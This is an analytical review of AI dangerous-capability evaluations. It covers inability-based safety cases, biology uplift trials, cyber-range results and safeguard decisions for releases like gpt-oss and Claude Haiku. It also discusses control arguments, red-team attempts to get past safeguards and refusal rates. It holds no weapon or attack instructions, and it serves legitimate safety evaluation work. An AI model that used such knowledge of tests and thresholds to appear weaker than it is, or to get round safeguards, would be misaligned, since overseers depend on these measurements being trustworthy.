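Customers use a model for months or years after its developer tests it. They build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, plan and check its work, and some of it will be better than anything the red team had. Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this. The developer could require a large margin of safety, which it might show by having the model fail much easier versions of the task. Or, if the model is not open-weight, the developer could follow progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if necessary.

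Developers also change the models themselves. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the later version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A safety case that relied on the model failing the industrial attack would no longer have been valid, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

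*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes safety cases as documents that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. An inability argument about AI needs the same maintenance, but much more often.

### What companies argued in 2025

AI companies rarely set out their reasoning this fully. In early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR said in the Transformer newsletter article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers relied implicitly on low benchmark scores. Their reasoning was that a model that could not pass a biology quiz would presumably be no use to someone making a bioweapon.

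By then, however, many of the scores were no longer low. Stein-Perlman read the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, even though the models often appeared to perform well. OpenAI judged that its model o3 could not yet give novices meaningful help with biological threats. Of the four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI reported, o3 did well on the first and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. There may be a good argument that a model with those scores is still safe, but OpenAI did not give one.

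His cyber example concerns Claude Opus 4. Anthropic treated simulated network attacks as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had passed two of three simulations. For Opus 4, the company reported only that performance was "generally higher" on all three and concluded that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. On a separate set of network puzzles, Opus 4 solved the one easy puzzle and one of three medium ones, which is more reassuring. Readers still could not tell what score would have worried Anthropic.

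In the early comments under the review on the forum LessWrong, nobody claimed to be replying for a company. One commenter defended Anthropic's high pass marks, arguing that the tests exaggerate a model's usefulness because real work requires long memory and continued learning. Active Site's trial later gave this view some support, because the volunteers had less success in the laboratory than many experts would have expected from the scores of mid-2025 models. OpenAI may have been right about o3. The complaint is that nobody could have known this from its report, and that a conclusion that happens to be true of one model gives no assurance about the next.

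Two months after the review, the companies' reports had improved, but mainly because the companies had changed their argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now all said that their strongest models might be dangerous in biology. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their protections against biological misuse, with decent evidence that the protections were robust. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own. The companies' case that the previous generation of models had been too weak to be dangerous was as thin as before.

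### How the argument expires in biology

A biology benchmark can help to clear a model as long as experts outscore the model, on the reasoning that a model that knows less than a trained biologist cannot replace one. Once the model outscores the biologist, this reasoning no longer applies and the benchmark stops giving negative results, though it may be as sensitive as before. The high score does not show that the model is dangerous either, because answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it.

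Models quickly approached or passed expert scores on biology tests. In July 2024 researchers released LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access. On UK AISI's question set, people with biology doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. A model first beat them in 2024, and later models have far surpassed them. By early 2025, o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR concluded in February 2026 that benchmarks alone could no longer settle whether a model was safe. It put the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, more than the $1.9 million Active Site spent on its trial.

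Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about its own LAB-Bench test when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, saying it no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that the company did not repeat this warning in its Claude 4 report.

When models start passing a test, evaluators can write a harder one, but failing a harder test is weaker evidence that a model is safe. A model that fails a first-year biology exam probably cannot help with a weapon, but one that fails a problem most professors cannot solve may still be able to supply all the information a terrorist needs. Easy tests therefore give stronger reassurance, but only for the short time before models can pass them. As models improve, developers have to rely on harder tests, and eventually on tests so hard that a dangerous model could fail them.

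### How it expires in cybersecurity

The apprentice in the cyber template was already a low bar when Goemans and colleagues wrote it. According to UK AISI, models began to complete apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and, in 2025, tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. The institute then moved to longer and more realistic tests, including cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

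The hardest of the newer ranges, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it, with stronger defences and no planted way in. A model starts with network access but no login details, and has to gain control of the research computers. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

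Before the Astra models, a developer could have used Zero Energy in an inability argument: Sol never broke in, so it cannot compromise a well-defended company without help. This may well be true of Sol acting alone in that set-up. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a faulty router setting that gave models an easier start than the institute intended. If Sol had the same advantage, its failure is even more convincing. But the institute did not measure how much a model could help a human attacker, and it said that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve results. Sol also succeeded on about one in seven of Irregular's challenges on real systems, so its score of zero on the hardest range was compatible with considerable ability elsewhere.

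The positive results don't show that the Astra models can break into every company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and the network's software lacked recent security updates. Even so, after these results nobody could cite Zero Energy as evidence in an inability argument for either Astra model.

The range also gave little warning. A developer who wants a margin of safety needs scores that rise gradually, so that it can tell when a model is nearing the threshold. On Zero Energy, one model never succeeded, and the next models tested succeeded in every completed run. Irregular's graded challenges are more useful. Sol scored well above zero on them, but neither Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the elite ones, so a developer can still measure the next model against these results.

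### A forecast and its outcome

In the early-2025 article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His prediction came true for biology within months. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not needed the company's ASL-3 protections, but in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with them because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI followed in July, and Google DeepMind and xAI in August, according to Stein-Perlman's follow-up. The companies could no longer show that these models were safe without protections, but none of them had shown that the models could enable a novice to build a working weapon.

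Shlegeris was right that the inability argument would weaken, and about where it would fail first, but it failed at different times for different dangers and models. It still held for smaller models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4 without the stronger protections. In cybersecurity, models did not defeat even the institute's weakly defended network until more than a year after the prediction. In February 2026 Anthropic was still arguing, though with growing difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating AI research.

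Where the argument that a model is too weak has failed, developers have turned to what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which holds that a model cannot cause a catastrophe given the restrictions around it. OpenAI's case for Astra includes monitoring, tighter limits for risky accounts and training the model to refuse. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol.

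Negative results also matter in a control argument, where testers try to get past the model's safeguards. The testers still have to be as inventive as real attackers, and their failure still has to mean that others would fail. The developer now has the advantage of being able to repair a safeguard when someone finds a hole in it. But Clymer and colleagues say a control argument requires the developer to keep the model's parameters secure, so the developer of an open-weight model cannot use one once the model starts passing tests for dangerous capabilities.

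## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

A model that outscores virologists on written questions may still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. An uplift trial tests this most directly, by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Randomised trials assign people to these groups by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average.

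The early trials dealt only with planning. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the research institute RAND in which 36 people with varying expertise planned a biological attack. Some had one of two language models, and the rest had only the internet. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only plans and plans made with the other slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the results partly reflect those refusals.

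In the same year OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) that the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These gains were not statistically significant either. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old. Neither trial tested whether anyone could carry out the plans.

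### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model finished and one without it did. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. A chemical test confirmed the right product for three people with the model and two without it.

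The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was a poor measure of uplift because people could mostly manage it without AI.

Active Site's trial had fifteen times as many people and much harder work. Between June and August 2025, its 153 volunteers came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but none could have more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

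The volunteers received safety training but no instruction in laboratory work. They had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one. Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more favorable one later.

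That outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Anyone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would need all three skills. Only nine people managed it, four with models and five without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The Active Site summary of the trial also gives the results for each task, including a warm-up and an extension:

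| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells. When Hong and colleagues counted all participants, the difference in success rates between people with and without models just missed significance (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. This is reasonable evidence of a real benefit, but it is weaker than the *P* value suggests because the researchers tested several tasks and analysed two sets of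 participants. A Bonferroni correction for just the four tasks would require a *P* value below 0.0125.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. These steps are far from independent, because someone who gets stuck early is missing from every later count, so one early lead can appear many times. Treating them as independent coin tosses, which would put the chance of such a result at about 1 in 180,000, therefore overstates the evidence. A better analysis counts only how far each person got. By that measure, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

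Finally, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks, a post-hoc analysis they decided on after seeing that few people had finished. It produced the 1.4-fold estimate for a typical task (1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62). The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated probability that models helped at all was 86% for a typical task and 78% for the sequence.

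### What the trial rules out

Before the trial, its designers assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. The results are hard to reconcile with a completion rate as high as 40.4%. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, even the top of the confidence interval implies that only about 17% of novices would finish in eight weeks with mid-2025 models.

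Because so few participants finished, the trial was much less able to detect a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of reaching significance if models doubled the odds of completing the sequence, and a 73% chance if they tripled them. By Bayes' rule, a nonsignificant result therefore cuts the probability of a doubling, relative to no effect, by a factor of only about 1.5. For a tripling, which is close to what the designers had assumed, the factor is about 3.5. The actual result is somewhat stronger evidence against both effects, because the group with models did slightly worse than the group without them.

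The pooled estimate gives a tighter bound, but it depends on treating the tasks as examples of a common type. It also describes the average novice, while a terrorist group needs only one member who succeeds. The researchers checked whether models helped some people more than others depending on their reasoning ability, biology experience or experience with language models, and found no such differences. They could check this only for the cell-growing task, because too few people had succeeded at the harder tasks.

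The trial also left out parts of a real project, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one continuous workflow. Some tasks, particularly assembling DNA, were easier than they would be in practice. A real attacker would face more obstacles, but a model might help with some of them, and the attacker could work for longer than 156 hours. Modest gains might also compound over a long project. A factor of 1.42 at each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all of them, though the trial's estimate for the core sequence, 1.32, gives no sign of this.

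Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos wanted a task that almost nobody could complete without AI, so that any help from it would be easy to detect. The task in Active Site's trial came close to this, and the trial shows the drawback of such tasks, which is that there are too few successes to compare if almost nobody succeeds with AI either. This would probably trouble the Los Alamos researchers less, because they think formal significance tests make little sense for uplift studies and would rather record in detail what people do and where they go wrong. Such records are a good way to learn how models help, but they are much less useful to somebody who wants to relax a safeguard and so needs to know how large the uplift could be.

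### Novices at a computer

Having a model helped novices much more when they did their biology on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports on 57 people who worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of the two conditions.

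The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from 5% without models to 17% with them. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of problems. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

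The exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. Everyone doing this problem received the key scientific paper, so the researchers think the task tested interpreting the paper rather than finding it. If they are right, much of the models' value elsewhere may come from finding the right information. But participants in this part of the study also did not receive a required section of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help.

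The study also had more general weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the test questions posted online. Some had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may have been better than a typical novice at getting answers from a model.

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Newer models cannot explain the difference, because both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill and judgement that are hard to learn from text. The volunteers' views support this. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, volunteers with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without came to think a model would have helped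 them more.

The results do not fit this explanation well, however. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The group with models did worse only at assembling DNA, which starts with a design problem that people can solve at a computer.

In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that had also worked on the computer-based study, published an analysis of the volunteers' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models had often given bad advice. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials for the DNA task, and 12 completed it. By the reanalysis, only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The original analysis had recorded 56 as having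 requested the right materials, which made most of the failures seem to have happened at the bench, but many of those 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones.

On this count, up to 41% of the people who could have succeeded at the practical work did so, instead of 21%. If all 60 had started with a correct design and succeeded at the same rate, about a third of the group with models would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the group without them. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the analysis weakens the idea that a lack of practical skill will hold novices back however good the models become. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

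Wrong answers from models are especially harmful to people who cannot recognise them. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked biologists to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological threat. Those who used models did slightly but not significantly worse than those who did not, and the models' false statements misled some of the users.

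Novices may also fail to get correct answers from a model that can produce them. In the computer-based study, models alone often beat novices working with models. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 0.49, while novices with models scored 0.25. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never gave them a picture of their work. More effort may not have helped, since neither heavier use nor more pictures predicted success at growing cells.

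The two studies also measured success differently. A novice answering written questions gets credit for each right answer, even one copied from a model, while a volunteer in a laboratory can lose weeks of work to one mistake. Laboratory results can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces a test built from raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers may not show the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results.

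The negative result may remain true for some time if the main obstacle is practical skill, but if it is bad advice, the result applies to a generation of models that developers have since replaced. The transcripts make bad advice look more important than it did when the trial came out, but only another laboratory trial could settle how much of the difference it explains.

### Trials with trained biologists

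Anthropic has run most of the published trials since 2025. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial was eighteen months old by then. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift* describes the uplift as notable and says it contributed to Anthropic's decision to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly.

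Later trials recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons and asked them to write a complete laboratory protocol for making a virus. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, ten people had the model and 11 did not. Anthropic reported that those with the model scored 1.97 times as high. In April 2026, Anthropic published a larger trial in its system card (a report released with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Each biologist had 16 hours. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

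Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these and were significantly better than those written without a model. They were still unusable, because even the best had two critical failures and nearly all had at least four.

Mythos Preview clearly helped biologists write better protocols, so the trial found uplift. But Anthropic had said it would regard the capability as notable only if the protocols averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and by that standard the result was negative. The standard is lenient in one respect, because a biologist who starts with a protocol containing four fatal errors may be able to find and correct some of them in the laboratory, which this trial did not test.

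The groups were small enough for chance to affect the results. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while those from the earlier trial of Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse at biology. The Opus 4.5 participants had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, and with ten people in each group, a difference of one failure may mean little. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human partner. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as those biologists wrote with its help.

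In a second trial in the same card, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Such a trial can test whether people with a model can reach a dangerous level of capability, but it cannot measure how much the model contributed because it has no comparison group working without one.

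In June 2026, Anthropic reported three more exercises with Claude Mythos 5. In the first, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, drew up attack plans, and every plan had at least one critical gap. In the second, a chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model got significantly more help, according to Anthropic, than three who had only the internet. In the third, which was harmless, six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist.

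Anthropic called the crop exercise the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be approaching its threshold for helping experts develop novel weapons. The company suggested that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, but there were only six pairs. If the specialists and generalists were equally good, the generalists would do at least this well one time in five. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with the 16 hours it took, but no pair worked without the model to test that estimate.

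The evidence is mixed on whether models help novices or trained people more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 trial and Anthropic's chemistry results for Mythos 5 gave some support to this view. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them pointed out that people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field, which is a good reason to doubt that impression.

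By mid-2026, nobody had published a trial of how much models help experienced biologists in a laboratory. This gap is serious because a trained biologist needs much less help than a novice to become dangerous, so a negative result from novices provides little reassurance about trained people. The written trials suggest that models help trained people, but they don't show whether better protocols lead to better laboratory work.

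### Counting the results

The table covers the trials that compared people who had a model with people who did not.

| Trial | People | Work | Result with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36, mixed expertise | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | Slightly better, not significant |
| Esvelt, 2025 | Trained biologists | Predictions | Slightly worse, not significant |
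| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Acquisition plans | Notably better |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 21 biologists | Written protocol | Score 1.97 times as high |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | Three-day laboratory task | Better, but too few people to tell |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | No significant difference in the main outcome |
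| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | 57 novices | Problems at a computer | Significantly better |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 28 biologists | Written protocol | Significantly better |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, June 2026 | 10 chemists | Written plans | Significantly better, according to Anthropic |

Five of the ten trials found clear uplift and five did not. This count is misleading, as it was for the heart attack drugs that Altman and Bland described, because most of the trials were small and at least two of the five without clear uplift still had results in that direction. The results vary with the kind of work and the age of the models. Neither laboratory trial found a significant benefit in its main outcome. The two planning trials from 2024 also found no clear uplift, while all three written or computer-based trials published in 2026 found it.

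Four of the five positive results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The small groups in those tests are a better reason to doubt the results than Anthropic's commercial interests, since a company has more to gain from finding that its model is harmless. *LLM Novice Uplift*, which is larger and mostly independent of the developers, also had a positive result.

No published trial combines current models, a real laboratory and enough people to detect a moderate effect, which are the conditions that matter most for today's decisions. Active Site says it intends to repeat its study, and Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill, but neither appears to have published results by the start of December 2026. The later trial closest in size was about hacking. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised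 trial of 157 people, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

### What a trial costs and when its answer arrives

Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, argues in an essay for METR that money is not the main obstacle to running more such trials. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading virology benchmark, but models often outgrow a benchmark within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap once researchers have recruited the participants.

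Skilled staff are harder to find. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, which included designing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting volunteers. Righetti thinks a repeat could go faster, although studies of experts would bring new difficulties. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

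Timing is a bigger problem. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. The volunteers got access to two new models, but only on days 28 and 35 of 39. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session and nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter protections. Even a conclusive negative result would have come too late to inform the decision to release it with those protections.

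By August 2026, Anthropic was saying in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its newer model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Anthropic based this judgement on its own capability assessments, not on a trial like Active Site's, so the judgement does not contradict the earlier result. But it would be unreasonable to argue from a trial of 2025 models that Fable 5 needs no safeguards.

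Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest running one or more large trials to find out exactly where models help, then using benchmarks to test those points. Either approach would keep a negative result useful for longer. If a trial showed that novices fail because models give bad advice on a particular kind of problem, a developer could test each new model on that problem and learn within days whether the negative result still applied.

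Not all developers have moved in that direction. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic relied on automated tests and on probing by experts and non-experts. It acknowledged that the automated tests might miss the risk from a model that simply makes biological research more productive. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions, MCNAIR urged the company to scale up its tests with people.

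Righetti's proposal also depends on being able to tighten safeguards after a release, so it would not work for open-weight models. For other models, a few months of extra risk may be tolerable while a trial runs, but the safeguards have to be ready when it ends. Filters for biological misuse probably take months to build, so Righetti advises companies to develop them before any trial shows they are needed.

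## How often low-danger findings have permitted release or lighter safeguards

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model indefinitely to run more safety tests, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, and its researchers wrote that their findings had "contributed to our decision to release the model". Developers rarely link a negative result to a release this directly.

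### The gpt-oss release

OpenAI first tested gpt-oss in the form that users would download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it scored below the levels that suggest High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. This result alone was weak reassurance, because an attacker could retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore fine-tuned the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested it again. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

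The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's three other tests. On a set of tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It scored below the human expert baseline of 54% at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

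In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of these puzzles to solve 75% of them. Somebody searching software for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but somebody attacking a live system would probably be detected. They also tested models on five simulated networks that they would expect a cybersecurity professional to break into. No model they tested, including o3, got into any of them without hints.

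OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. If anything, the comparison exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models.

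OpenAI had two arguments for release, one about how dangerous gpt-oss was in itself and one about how much danger it added. The second has better support but is a poor guide to policy, because every developer could say that its model was only slightly more capable than the last. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of such releases could eventually take open models past the High threshold. The first argument depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3, which the company had barely explained. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but one of four biology tests, the exception being a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions. Much of the case that either model was below High therefore depended on that one test, which OpenAI had to correct during the study because an earlier version overstated the models' scores.

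METR reviewed the method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR was satisfied on five of the urgent ones. In the sixth, it asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High capability and the reasons for them. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI made a serious attempt to bring out dangerous abilities, but they cannot tell how far the results fell below the thresholds.

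The review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for improvements that it could make within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what would happen if, for example, a biology company retrained the model with more resources than OpenAI assumed an attacker would have and then published the result.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that releasing the model would cause roughly 2,000 more expected deaths from bioterrorism than not releasing it. Even a one in a thousand chance of an attack that killed two million people would produce that expected toll. He still thought the release would save more lives than it took over the longer term, and he tentatively supported it, but the deaths made him reluctant to endorse it strongly. One benefit he mentioned was that Redwood and similar organisations could do better safety research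 with the model.

Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect turn out to meet the High threshold in biology, and a 35% chance for o3. He accepted the tests as fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models, but he did not think they ruled out High capability. His position shows that someone can support a release without believing the negative result the developer cites for it. He may have been too pessimistic about the model. Another commenter argued that gpt-oss was much weaker in practice than its test scores implied and posed almost no risk, and Greenblatt agreed that it might be weaker than it looked.

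### Lighter safeguards for weaker models

By October 2025, Anthropic's two latest models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The company then released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku says the company ran its tests specifically to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The tests were all automated. Anthropic ran no trials with people and no sessions in which experts probed Haiku for dangerous help. Because Anthropic did not regard Haiku as a frontier model, it also did not ask government partners to test the model before release. It tested versions of the model that would not refuse dangerous requests, and reported results from whichever version scored highest on most tests.

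The case relied heavily on a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which already had ASL-2 safeguards. Haiku scored clearly lower than Sonnet 4 on three of the five biology evaluations. On one long virology task, Haiku scored 0.76, which was closer to the 0.85 of Opus 4.1, a model with stricter safeguards, than to Sonnet 4's 0.60. On another, it scored only 0.17 against Sonnet 4's 0.58, which Anthropic took as a sign that Haiku was not reliably good at the genetic design work involved. Anthropic also used hard software problems to check for the ability to automate AI research. Haiku solved 36.6% of them, below the 50% that would have raised concern.

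This is reasonable evidence that Haiku was no more dangerous than Sonnet 4. But if Sonnet 4 was wrongly judged safe enough for ASL-2, Haiku's tests could not correct that mistake. The gpt-oss argument has the same structure, with o3 in place of Sonnet 4. Such comparisons take little effort and let a developer clear a small model in days, but the new model's clearance can never be more reliable than that of the model it is compared with.

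The lighter safeguards probably benefited Anthropic and its customers. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it said the filters moderately increased the cost of running a model. That increase matters more for a model that customers choose for its speed and low price.

The exemption for small models lasted about a year. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it treats Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to Haiku 4.5, as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Haiku 5.5 therefore has automated filters against such requests, which Haiku 4.5 did not need. Anthropic again relied on automated tests alone when it decided that Haiku 5.5 did not also need the broader filters on Claude Opus 5.5, which restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm.

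In September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also released without those broader filters. Anthropic estimated that it was much less able than Opus 5.5 to help develop new kinds of weapon, partly because it struggled with long, open-ended research. The decision depended on finding a specific weakness, since the two models were close on Anthropic's overall capability index, at 167.9 for Sonnet 5.5 and 169.1 for Opus 5.5.

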